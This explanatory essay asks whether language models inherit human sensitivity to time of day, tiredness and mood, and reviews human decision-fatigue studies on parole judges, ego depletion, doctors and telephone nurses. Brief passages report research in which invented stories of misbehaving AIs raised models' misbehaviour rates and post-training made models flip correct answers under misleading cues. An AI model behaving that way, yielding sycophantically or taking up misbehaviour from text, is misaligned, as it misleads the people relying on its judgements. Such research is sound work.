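# Do language models inherit people's sensitivity to time of day, season, tiredness and mood?

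## How a human bias could pass from text into a model

Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and then usually train it further to behave as an assistant. Human writing reflects human habits of judgement, and researchers have spent several years cataloguing which of those habits appear in models. Most of the habits they have catalogued are ones that people show at any hour, such as relying on a number that somebody has just mentioned. Psychologists have also reported that people judge differently when they are tired or hungry, when it is late, or when it is December, though critics dispute much of this work. Two ideas recur in it: *decision fatigue*, the claim that making many decisions in a row worsens the later ones or pushes them towards easy defaults, and *incidental mood*, a feeling caused by something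 unrelated to the decision at hand. People wrote the training text while tired, cheerful or up too late, and they also wrote about those states, so a model might answer differently when its prompt mentions one.

Suppose a bank asks a model to approve or decline a loan based on a file that lists the applicant's income, debts and payment history. A stamp in the header shows that the reviewer opened the file at 1 a.m. If only the stamp were changed, to 10 a.m., the applicant would be just as creditworthy, but the model's answer might still change.

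The stamp is a *situational cue*, a detail about the circumstances of a judgement (the date, the hour, tiredness, mood) that has no bearing on the right answer. A cue like this creates a *situational bias* if it consistently shifts judgements in a predictable direction. The bias is also an *inherited bias* if the model shows it because the training text contains or describes the same bias in people. A model's answers may instead shift because of *prompt sensitivity*. Models often change their answers after any small change of wording, even a typo, and these changes have no human-like direction. The bank wants *invariance*, an answer that stays the same when only the irrelevant cue changes.

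### Everything in the prompt counts

A language model is formally a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it, as Andreas explained in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). Those tokens include the 1 a.m. stamp, and nothing in the design marks it as an administrative detail. The same is true of today's date when the *system prompt* includes it. The system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message, often out of the user's sight.

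So the stamp can affect the answer, but that alone gives no reason to expect the model to answer like a tired person. The reason to expect this is that estimating who is writing a document helps a model predict what comes next. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia to show this. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, including any contradictions between them. Each article had one unnamed author. After a small network had trained on 10,000 of these articles, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article, with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for one type made it write that type's statements 89% of the time.

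Real human data gives a similar result. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on the characters of 16 million online chess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model still learned to encode how good the players were. A classifier on its internal activations could separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Pushing the activations towards "low skill" cut the model's win rate against a weak setting of the Stockfish chess engine from 69.6% to 11.9%. The model could still play better, but it played badly because its estimate of the player's skill had dropped. A model might estimate a writer's tiredness in a similar way, although ordinary prose may reveal tiredness far less clearly than chess moves reveal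 skill.

All this applies most directly to a *base model*, which has had only the prediction training. A base model given the loan file continues it the way such files tend to continue, including the decisions people make when filling them in at 1 a.m. *Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward the replies that people or automatic checks prefer. The most likely next words are now those of an assistant, and the assistant in the example replies does not get tired. Post-training could therefore remove a situational bias, but it could also add one, because it teaches the model to respond to whatever the user mentions.

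### Errors, stories and findings

A bias about tiredness could reach a model by three routes, and they lead to different expectations.

The most direct route is through errors. Tired people make mistakes in what they write, and if their text also carries a trace of their state (a late timestamp, a grumble about the hour), a good predictor will predict more mistakes after that trace, even if nobody mentions fatigue as a cause. Chess again provides the clearest demonstration. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a model to imitate human moves and gave it the players' clocks along with the board. In positions where the human had less than 5% of the starting time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the model 11.4%. When the model was given the same positions with a clock showing plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.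 A twin model with no access to the clock blundered at 9.5%. Over the whole range of time pressure, that twin played worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who had almost none, as one would expect from a blend of unhurried and hurried play.

A loan file is a much harder case than chess. Every chess position came with an exact clock reading, the training set held 1.8 billion positions, and the human decline was large, with average loss per move, as scored by a chess engine, more than doubling between comfortable and critical positions. Few documents record how tired their author was. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Human Language Models* that people's language shifts with their changing states, yet standard training gives the model no information about the author, as if one universal author had written everything. The model would therefore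 have to learn any link between the hour and the errors from traces in the text. If it picks up the bias by learning from those errors, its shift should be no bigger than the human one, and it should disappear where people show no effect.

Stories are different, because they need not be true. Novels, jokes and advice columns often show exhausted people making mistakes. A model that learned from them would pick up the popular belief about tiredness, which may greatly exaggerate the real effect, and the word "exhausted" should affect it more than a timestamp alone. Nobody has traced a fatigue bias to fiction, but there is a close analogue. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch while varying only the text about AI systems. Adding invented documents in which AIs misbehave, about 1% of the total, raised the rate at which the models chose the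 misbehaving option from 45% to 51%. Documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%, and most of that benefit survived post-training. Descriptions can clearly shape behaviour, but the evidence is weaker for the harmful direction, because the increase did not carry over to questions that the invented documents were not based on, and it disappeared after post-training.

A model could also pick up a bias from textbooks, papers and news stories that report psychology experiments. A model that learned a bias this way should reproduce the published effect, even if it later failed to replicate, and should do so most strongly when the prompt resembles a famous experiment. It might also overcorrect, because writing about biases often includes advice on resisting them. In a test of illusions about how long events feel, Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, found that 38.6% of one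 model's reasoning traces referred, unprompted, to psychological research or a named theory. The model gave the textbook answer no more often in those traces than in the rest.

### How small an inherited error would be

A short formula covers the case where the cue works by changing the model's estimate of the writer:

P(answer | cue) = sum over writer states of P(state | cue) × P(answer | state)

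In other words, the predicted answer is an average of the answers typical of each state the writer might be in, weighted by how probable the cue makes that state. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out the general form, with a hidden "concept" behind each document in place of the writer's state. They proved that a prompt with enough worked examples makes the model settle on the right concept, provided the concepts are distinct enough. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text exactly and that the text comes from a simple statistical process. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats prompting as inference over concepts from pretraining. The version above adds the assumption that the cue affects the answer only through the writer's state.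 A single stamp gives much less evidence than a string of worked examples, so it should shift the weights on the writer's possible states only a little.

As an invented example, suppose rested writers err on 10% of loan files and tired writers on 12%. Suppose also that the chance that the writer is tired is 0.2 with the morning stamp and 0.5 with the 1 a.m. stamp.

- Morning: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 12% = 10.4% errors
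- 1 a.m.: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 12% = 11.0% errors

The stamp more than doubles the chance that the writer is tired, but the error rate rises by only 0.6 of a percentage point. The shift equals the change in the probability of tiredness (0.3 here) times the gap between tired and rested people (2 points), so it can never exceed the human gap. An experimenter would need about 42,000 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The *effect size*, a standardised measure of how large a difference is, is about 0.02 on Cohen's h, which compares two proportions. The conventional threshold for a "small" h is 0.2. Even a stamp that made tiredness certain would raise errors only to 12%, and detecting that would take about 6,100 answers per condition. Testing the same files under both stamps, or reading the model's probabilities directly instead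 of sampling answers, would reduce the number of answers needed.

Stories could produce a much larger effect. Suppose tired clerks in the training text err 40% of the time, because stories usually include them for their mistakes. The same timestamp then raises the error rate from 16% to 25%, and about 310 answers per condition are enough to detect the difference. So if a modest experiment finds a clear timestamp effect, and the human effect is small, tired people's real errors are an unlikely explanation. A stereotype or plain prompt sensitivity would fit better.

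### Four tests for an inherited bias

A changed answer alone is weak evidence of an inherited situational bias. It should pass four tests before it counts as a possible case.

1. The cue is irrelevant to the task. If the stamp recorded when the applicant applied, rather than when the reviewer opened the file, a lender might reasonably treat it as information about the applicant.
2. The shift runs in the human direction. This requires knowing the human direction, which for fatigue is itself under dispute.
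3. It holds over many wordings or dates. "1 a.m.", "01:20" and "shortly after one at night" should all push the same way.
4. It exceeds ordinary prompt sensitivity, as measured by harmless edits of similar size, such as a different file number.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* how much it matters to compare models with people and to test harmless edits. They changed survey questions in five ways known to sway people, such as reversing the order of the options, and in three ways that don't, such as adding typos. None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five biases, and all nine also shifted significantly after typos or scrambled letters. Without the typo condition, a study could easily have reported some of those models as human-like. The models are old now (Llama 2 and GPT-3.5), but the design is still the right one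 to copy.

Tests of current models also need many wordings. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times directly and then once in each of 30 everyday scenarios. They multiplied the share of direct answers that went to the model's favourite by the share of scenarios in which it gave that favourite again. A high product marks a "deep" bias, while a strong favourite that does not persist across the scenarios is a "shallow" one. Across 4,442 such questions and four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet-5, only about a quarter of the strong favourites were deep, but an experiment with one phrasing would have counted them all.

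### Pretraining or post-training?

The usual explanation, given in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024), is that people's cognitive biases affect what they write, and models can pick up those biases in training. If that is the whole explanation, base models should already have the biases. But an early study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), tested three biases and found them stronger in models that had been through post-training. Other work found the reverse. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites both results, noting that some intuitive biases of earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT, while instruction tuning gave other models biases that their base versions lacked.

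Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction data by experiment. They finetuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both the instruction dataset originally used to turn each into an assistant and the other model's dataset, repeating every combination with three random seeds. They scored each resulting model on 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to matched prompts with and without the biasing element. Models should have similar bias profiles when they share a dataset if instruction data causes the biases, or when they share a base model if pretraining does.

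The models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Changing the random seed changed individual scores but mostly not their direction. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

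This is good evidence that the base model matters more than the instruction data, but weaker evidence that the biases came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text, 0.104 is a low score in absolute terms, and the tuning only approximated the full process. Another difficulty is that, on the three biases for which Itzhak and colleagues print before-and-after scores, the base models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, and large biases appeared only after tuning. Their explanation is that pretraining creates a latent bias and tuning makes it visible.

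Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for a latent bias of that kind and found little. They counted "flips", questions that a model answered correctly until a misleading cue led it to a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B flipped 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after post-training. Three other model families showed a similar pattern. The exception was Qwen-2.5, whose base model flipped more often than its assistant version, possibly because its pretraining data included text from earlier assistants. In OLMo-2, for which every training stage is public, the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% at supervised fine-tuning. Except in Qwen, the base models' internal activations held a clear trace of only one cue, a direct suggestion from the user. The cue most like a timestamp, an irrelevant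 but true fact, left a faint trace, and even that cue differed from "1 a.m." in pointing towards a particular wrong answer.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate deep biases, which are stable leanings, from shallow ones, which depend on how the prompt is worded. Vo and colleagues followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through all its training stages. Deep biases rose only from 9.8% of questions after pretraining to 12.6% at the end, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. This suggests that stable leanings come mostly from pretraining and that post-training makes the model much more sensitive to wording. The questions concerned favourite answers rather than errors of judgement, so extending the finding to tired loan officers is a guess. If it holds, a timestamp effect that appears only after post-training, and only in some wordings, is probably prompt sensitivity. An effect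 that is already present in the base model and survives rewording is much more likely to be inherited.

Human bias could also enter during post-training, when raters compare replies and developers train a reward model on their choices to score further replies. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that the raters' cognitive biases become part of the reward model and can be amplified. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that much of a reward model's behaviour comes from the language model it is built on. A rater who grows tired and careless late in a shift would make the model slightly worse at every hour. The model would become worse specifically at 1 a.m. only if the prompts that tired raters judged carried late timestamps.

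## Hungry judges and tired nurses: the human evidence on fatigue

We need to know which way tiredness shifts people's answers, and how far, before we can tell whether a model's answers at 1 a.m. shift the same way. The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. People usually retell it as a story about judges who free prisoners after lunch and keep them locked up when hungry.

### The parole study

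*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Nearly four in five rulings concerned parole or similar early release, and the rest concerned conditions, such as a request to remove a tracking device. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

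At the start of each session the judges granted about 65% of requests. The share fell steadily to nearly zero by the end, then jumped back to about 65% after the food break. All eight judges ruled more favourably at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments, rehabilitation plans, sex, ethnicity and each judge's general leniency. They also checked whether judges were using up a daily quota of approvals, but a judge who had granted many requests that day was, if anything, more likely to grant the next one.

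The researchers counted a decision to postpone as a rejection, because it also leaves the prisoner in prison for now. Postponements made up 48% of the rejections, so "nearly zero" does not mean that the judges refused almost everyone outright.

The researchers proposed that making one decision after another drains a judge's mental resources, and that a drained judge picks the easier option, which is to leave things as they are. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average, against 5.21 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long (90 words against 47), which suggests that refusing was easier. When the researchers put both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed into one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. That hints that the cause was deciding rather than the passage of time, although cases and time rose together so closely that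 their effects are hard to separate.

Danziger and colleagues were more careful than most people who cite them. They acknowledged that they had not measured the judges' mental resources or mood, and that they could not separate the effects of food and rest because every break included both. So even if the pattern is real and psychological, the data can't show that hunger caused it.

### Was the order of the cases random?

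The inference holds only if the tenth prisoner in a session had, on average, as good a case as the first. Danziger and colleagues argued that this was true because the judge chose when to take a break without knowing what case came next. The order of cases depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room from which they could not follow the proceedings. In surveys, neither the lawyers nor the board members knew that a case's position in the session mattered.

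Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this the same year. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they get parole less often anyway. The original team replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for representation. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

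*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, using newly collected case files from the same setting as the original study. Two of the four researchers had worked on that study, so this is not an independent replication. The approval rate again fell over a session, but only from about 60% to about 30%. Early and late cases differed clearly on one of the 12 characteristics the team compared. Prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, as the critics had said.

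By their figures, lawyers were 17 percentage points more common in the first three cases of a session than in later ones, and a prisoner with a lawyer was 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two suggests that representation explains roughly 3 points of the decline, which is a small part of it, at least in the newer data. The researchers also reweighted the cases to remove the imbalance, and analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Both times they concluded that lawyers did not drive the result.

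It is still unclear what did determine the order. The 2011 paper suggests it was the lawyers' arrival times, but only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer. The 2025 paper, citing officials, says that the prison service set the order at random, with some disruption from late vans and traffic. If cases that were stronger in ways nobody recorded, such as having fewer pending charges, tended to come first, the effect of position would look bigger than it is. Meier and colleagues estimate that such unrecorded differences would have to be more than three times as influential as the recorded ones to account for the whole effect.

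### An unbiased judge with one eye on the clock

Glöckner's own explanation depends on when judges take breaks, and requires neither tiredness nor a skewed case order. A judge might decide every case correctly, hear cases in random order and want a break after about an hour. Before each case, she roughly estimates how long it will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. If it would run past the hour, she takes her break and hears that case first when she returns. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases she puts off are disproportionately ones she will grant.

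He simulated this judge on 10,000 cases, 36% of which called for a favourable ruling, as in the real data. In one version of the simulation, with five minutes left before the break, only 12% of the favourable cases were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones.

- Favourable cases that fit: 36% × 12% = 4.3% of all cases
- Unfavourable cases that fit: 64% × 46% = 29.4% of all cases
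- Favourable share of the cases that fit: 4.3 ÷ (4.3 + 29.4) = 13%

The judge applies the same standards as before, yet the favourable share has dropped from 36% to 13%. Her postponed cases then open the next session, which raises the approval rate there to about 45%. A second distortion is that late positions in the graph come from an unusual set of sessions. A session reaches its twelfth or thirteenth case only if most of its cases were quick, and quick cases are mostly refusals.

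The size of the artefact depends on how much case lengths vary. The figures of 12% and 46% assume a standard deviation of 2 minutes, which Glöckner chose because a wider bell curve would have produced many cases of negative length. The real standard deviation was about 5 minutes. With that value, 32% of favourable and 48% of unfavourable cases fit, and the favourable share falls only to 27%. Glöckner also ran a version with a skewed distribution, which is more realistic, and its settings imply a share of 28%. He reports a downward slope in both versions, so the mechanism is sound, but a fall to 13% is near the largest it can produce with five minutes left.

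The simulated judge also needs some foresight about how long a case will take, and Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges learned about a case only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner therefore simulated a judge who stops once the hour is up. The artefact disappeared, but it returned when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original graph had. The case that runs past the hour is likely to be long, and therefore favourable, so trimming the ends of sessions removes approvals. With the trimming and a slight correlation between successive rulings, the approval rate fell by about 15 percentage points.

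Glöckner himself estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, which is less than the original study found. Time management also doesn't easily explain why approvals were high for the first case of the morning too. Judges would have had to hold cases overnight, which he thinks is unlikely.

Meier and colleagues tested his account on their newer data. If judges save long cases for after the break, the first cases in a session should be longer than the last. They found no clear difference, but the test is imprecise. The estimated change in length is 0.04 minutes per position, with a standard error of 0.16, so cases could still become 2.7 minutes shorter over ten positions. That is more than the whole gap in length between favourable and unfavourable rulings in the 2011 data.

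Their other checks are more convincing. The decline in approvals was about as steep when they left out the last five minutes of every session. It shrank but did not disappear when they left out the first three cases or the last three. With all their controls, each additional case after a break lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

### Too large to be psychological

Glöckner also calculated that the original effect, a fall from 65% to 5%, corresponds to a Cohen's d of 1.96. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention anything above 0.8 counts as large.

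The experimental psychologist Daniël Lakens dismissed the finding because of that number alone. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017), he compares it with the height difference between 21-year-old Dutch men and women, which is about 13 centimetres, also has a d of about 2, and is obvious without a study. If hunger affected people's minds as strongly, he argues, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45 a.m.", and we would long ago have banned driving before lunch. He also searched a review of effect sizes in social psychology for comparable effects. The largest he found, at 2.26, was that psychological ratings are reliable, which is close to true by definition.

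This is a good argument against the claim that tiredness alone took approvals from 65% to nearly zero. It is a weaker argument against tiredness having any effect, because time management, case order and fatigue could each have contributed a little to the drop. A large d can also result from a small standard deviation. If most parole requests are close calls, a slight increase in a judge's reluctance could change many of the decisions.

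The newer data make the finding less implausible. A fall from 60% to 30% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.7, and the adjusted estimate of 14 points over ten cases to about 0.3. Many ordinary psychological effects are that large. The size of the effect doesn't establish that depletion causes it, but psychologists have tested depletion directly.

### Does self-control run out?

Danziger and colleagues took their explanation from laboratory work on *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, half the participants do a task that demands self-control while the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

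Hundreds of experiments seemed to confirm this, and an early meta-analysis estimated a medium-to-large average effect. Later analyses suggested that researchers had mostly published the experiments that found the effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* recounts this history and reports another failure to find it, using data from Many Labs 3, a large joint replication project.

*A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016) reported the results of the same experiment run by 23 laboratories on more than 2,100 people, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The effect size was d = 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dang (2016) replied in a commentary that the first task may not have depleted anyone. In the classic version, people cross out every letter "e" on a page until it becomes a habit, then have to resist the habit when the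 rules change. The replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit, so participants had little to resist.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to avoid this sort of objection by asking specialists in ego depletion to propose the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people, and each laboratory used one of two procedures. In one, participants did the letter-crossing task with the habit phase restored, and researchers then timed how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. In the other, participants wrote a story, some under restrictions such as avoiding certain letters, and then answered estimation questions that require careful thought.

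The effect was again not significant (d = 0.06), and the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was a modest one of around 0.3. But the team had excluded 30% of the participants under rules it set in advance. With everybody included, d rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant, and the data no longer favoured either hypothesis. The effect also seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. This finding was exploratory, but it leaves open the possibility that the tasks did not tire most people enough. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, concluded that the test did not settle the question.

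The most favourable of the large replications is *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), which covered 12 laboratories and 1,775 people. Participants first did a Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word for a different colour, and then an antisaccade task, in which they look away from a sudden signal. The depletion effect was small but statistically significant, with a d of 0.10, or 0.16 without the people who might have been responding at random.

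If parole approvals started at 65%, an effect of d = 0.10 would lower them to 61%, and d = 0.16 would lower them to 58%. The laboratory effect, if it exists, is far too small to produce anything like the original graph. But the demanding tasks in these experiments are much shorter than a working day, so researchers have to study people at work to find out what a long run of decisions does.

### Prescriptions late in the day

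Doctors are useful for studying fatigue because they see patients one after another and leave records. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) used 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian GPs. They predicted that GPs would favour the easier choice more as the day went on. Prescriptions for antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) should therefore rise, because patients with an infection or pain often expect a prescription, and writing one is less work than explaining why they don't need it. Prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, and osteoporosis drugs should fall, because these drugs prevent future illness, and a GP has to remember to raise the subject and persuade the patient.

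Three of the five predictions came true. After 15 more patients, the odds of a prescription were 8.7% higher for antibiotics, 21.9% lower for statins and 25.0% lower for osteoporosis drugs. All three results also appeared in older records. Opioid prescriptions did not change. Benzodiazepine prescriptions were predicted to rise but fell, though that result did not appear in the older records.

An 8.7% rise in the odds is modest in absolute terms, as it would take the antibiotic rate from about 12.1% of consultations to 13.0%. The pattern may also have a cause other than fatigue, because the analysis adjusted for the patient's age, sex and several other characteristics, but not for the reason for the visit. If people with sudden infections get the late appointments and people due for a routine check book the morning, antibiotic prescriptions will rise over the day and statin prescriptions will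 fall even if doctors don't tire.

Comparing patients with the same diagnosis can reduce this problem. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) does this using 2 million consultations in the Israeli army. The researchers looked at antibiotics for upper respiratory infections and spinal X-rays for lower back pain because earlier work suggested that both were sensitive to decision fatigue. Doctors in earlier studies had prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on. In the army, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 9.7% of soldiers with an upper respiratory infection at 8 a.m. and 8.8% at 4 p.m., with no consistent trend in between. Spinal X-rays for lower back pain showed no consistent trend either.

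Other decisions did change over the day. Doctors gave sick leave in 12.4% of consultations at 8 a.m. but 8.0% at 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Gutman and colleagues attribute both changes to decision fatigue, arguing that tired military doctors fall back on whatever suits the organisation. But this comparison does not hold patients' diagnoses constant, and soldiers who come at 8 a.m. may well be sicker, or want the day off more, than those who come at 4 p.m.

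A larger problem is that researchers can explain almost any trend after the fact as a shift toward the easier option. Refusing sick leave could be easier for the doctor because it avoids trouble with commanders, but granting it could also be easier because it avoids an argument with the patient. Decision fatigue would therefore also have explained a rise in sick leave during the day.

### The Swedish telephone nurses

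Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, make the same criticism of the whole literature, and they designed their study to avoid the problem. It was a *registered report*, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They had already explored 203,100 older calls to find a fair way to test the idea, and they then ran the chosen tests on new calls.

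The calls went to 1177, a Swedish health line where nurses rate the urgency of each caller's problem on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". The work is demanding, with about 21 calls in a typical shift and few pauses. Earlier research on a medical helpline had found that nurses became more cautious later in a shift, so this was a promising place to look for effects of fatigue.

The rota at 1177 comes close to an experiment that randomly assigns nurses to be tired or fresh and then gives them the same callers. Morning and afternoon shifts overlap between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. During the overlap, the morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about 4 calls for the afternoon nurses. The system assigns incoming calls practically at random, so both groups draw on the same pool of callers at the same time of day. The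 nurses also rotate between the two shifts, so the morning group is unlikely to consist of a different sort of person.

The researchers predicted that a tired nurse would gather less information and rely more on habit, so she would more often give the rating she usually gives to that type of complaint. They also predicted that she would give higher urgency ratings, since sending someone to a doctor is the safe choice when she has not ruled out something serious. They tested both predictions in the overlap window, and again by comparing calls just before a break with calls just after it.

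All four tests gave evidence against decision fatigue. Tired nurses in the overlap window had 7% higher odds of giving their usual rating, and their urgency ratings were slightly higher (d = 0.05). Both differences could easily be due to chance. The differences around breaks were just as small and were opposite to what decision fatigue predicts. For each test, the researchers calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In every test, the data were more than 22 times more likely under no effect than under the predicted effect.

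Those Bayes factors look more decisive than they are. The models allowed in advance for effects of ten points or more on a scale from 0 to 4. When a hypothesis includes effects that large, data showing a tiny difference will favour zero by a wide margin, even if a tiny effect exists. The 95% interval for the urgency ratings in the overlap window is more informative, running from just below zero to a d of 0.10. So a very small effect on urgency remains possible, but the study practically excludes the d of 0.20 that the team was looking for. They chose that target by halving an earlier result for orthopaedic surgeons, who scheduled about 40% of their first patients for an operation and only about 20% of their last.

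The same records show how an effect of the time of day could be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. The rise is probably due to different people calling at night, when other clinics have closed, because tired and fresh nurses who answered calls in the same half-hour gave almost the same ratings. A researcher who used the hour as a stand-in for fatigue could have reported the rise as decision fatigue. Many of the earlier studies relied on this kind of trend.

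The study has limits. The researchers didn't ask the nurses how tired they felt, and had to infer breaks from gaps between calls. Unlike a judge with a thick file and six minutes to decide, the nurses also had software that guided them through a caller's symptoms, which might keep their judgements steady when their attention flags.

### How much is left

The table converts proportions and odds into Cohen's d, using the same method as Glöckner, so the results are easier to compare. A positive d means a shift in the direction the researchers attribute to fatigue.

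| Source | Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | Parole approvals, start and end of a session | 1.96 |
| Meier and colleagues | Parole approvals, start and end of a session | 0.7 |
| Meier and colleagues | Parole approvals ten cases later, with controls | 0.3 |
| Vohs and colleagues | Laboratory self-control task | 0.06 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | Laboratory self-control task | 0.10 |
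| Maier and colleagues | Antibiotics, 15 patients later | 0.05 |
| Maier and colleagues | Statins, 15 patients later | 0.13 |
| Gutman and colleagues | Sick leave, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. | 0.27 |
| Gutman and colleagues | Antibiotics, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. | −0.06 |
| Andersson and colleagues | Urgency ratings, six more hours at work | 0.05 |

The larger effects come from studies that could not fully control which cases arrived when. Where researchers assigned people to conditions, or the rota came close to doing so, the effect is 0.10 or less. We would expect this pattern if much of the apparent fatigue effect in the field studies comes from changes in the cases. It could also mean that parole judges differ from nurses. The newer parole data are rigorous enough that an order effect in that court remains plausible, though nobody has shown what causes it.

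People do get tired at work, and Meier and colleagues cite experiments in which mental performance declined over a long stretch on a single task. Andersson and colleagues say they dispute only fatigue's supposed effect on decisions, not the experience of it. But the evidence poorly supports the stronger claim that a few hours of making decisions substantially changes what experts decide, across professions and in a predictable direction.

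This makes the "human direction" hard to define when testing a language model, because the easy default differs from job to job. It may be refusing parole, prescribing an antibiotic, forgetting to prescribe a statin or sending a caller to hospital. An experimenter has to name the default before running the test, as Andersson and colleagues did, or any shift will look human.

The human effect is also very small, which would make it hard to detect in a model. Suppose the true gap between tired and fresh professionals is a d of 0.10, the largest value readily compatible with the nurse data on urgency ratings. Given the timestamp from the loan example, a model that had learned only from tired people's real decisions should shift by a d of about 0.03. Detecting that shift would take roughly 17,000 independent answers per condition.

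## Time of day, season, weather and mood in people and in their writing

Tiredness is not the only thing that changes with the hour stamped on the loan file. Alertness also follows a body clock, and mood may depend on the time of day, the season or the weather. If any of these circumstances shifts people's judgements, a language model could have learned the shift from their writing, provided that the writing also contains signs of that circumstance. The evidence on judgement comes mostly from experiments and court records, while the best evidence on writing comes from half a billion Twitter posts.

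### Are people more honest in the morning?

Kouchaki and Smith (2014), in *The Morning Morality Effect*, reasoned that ordinary life uses up self-control, so people should be worse at resisting a chance to cheat in the afternoon than in the morning. In their first experiment, 62 undergraduates looked at 100 squares, each with 20 dots and a diagonal line through it, and said which side of the line had more dots. The researchers paid 5 cents for every answer of "right" and half a cent for every "left", whether or not the answer was correct. On 34 of the squares the left side clearly had more dots, so a student who answered "right" was probably giving a false answer for the money. Students did this about 24 times in the afternoon and 20 times in the morning. A second experiment with another 62 students found a similar gap, with 20 such answers in the afternoon and 16 in the morning.

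The students had chosen their own sessions, however, and less honest students may prefer afternoons. To address this, Kouchaki and Smith recruited American adults online for the last two experiments and randomly assigned them a time. In the third experiment, 102 people could earn 25 cents by sending a partner a true message or 50 cents by sending a false one. In the afternoon 65% lied, compared with 43% in the morning. In the fourth, 48 people reported how many number puzzles they had solved, and ten of the puzzles had no solution. The afternoon group claimed to have solved 4.5 of those ten on average, and the morning group 2.6. Random assignment didn't fully determine who took part at each time, because about a fifth of the people assigned in the third experiment never completed it, and more than a quarter of those who started the fourth dropped out.

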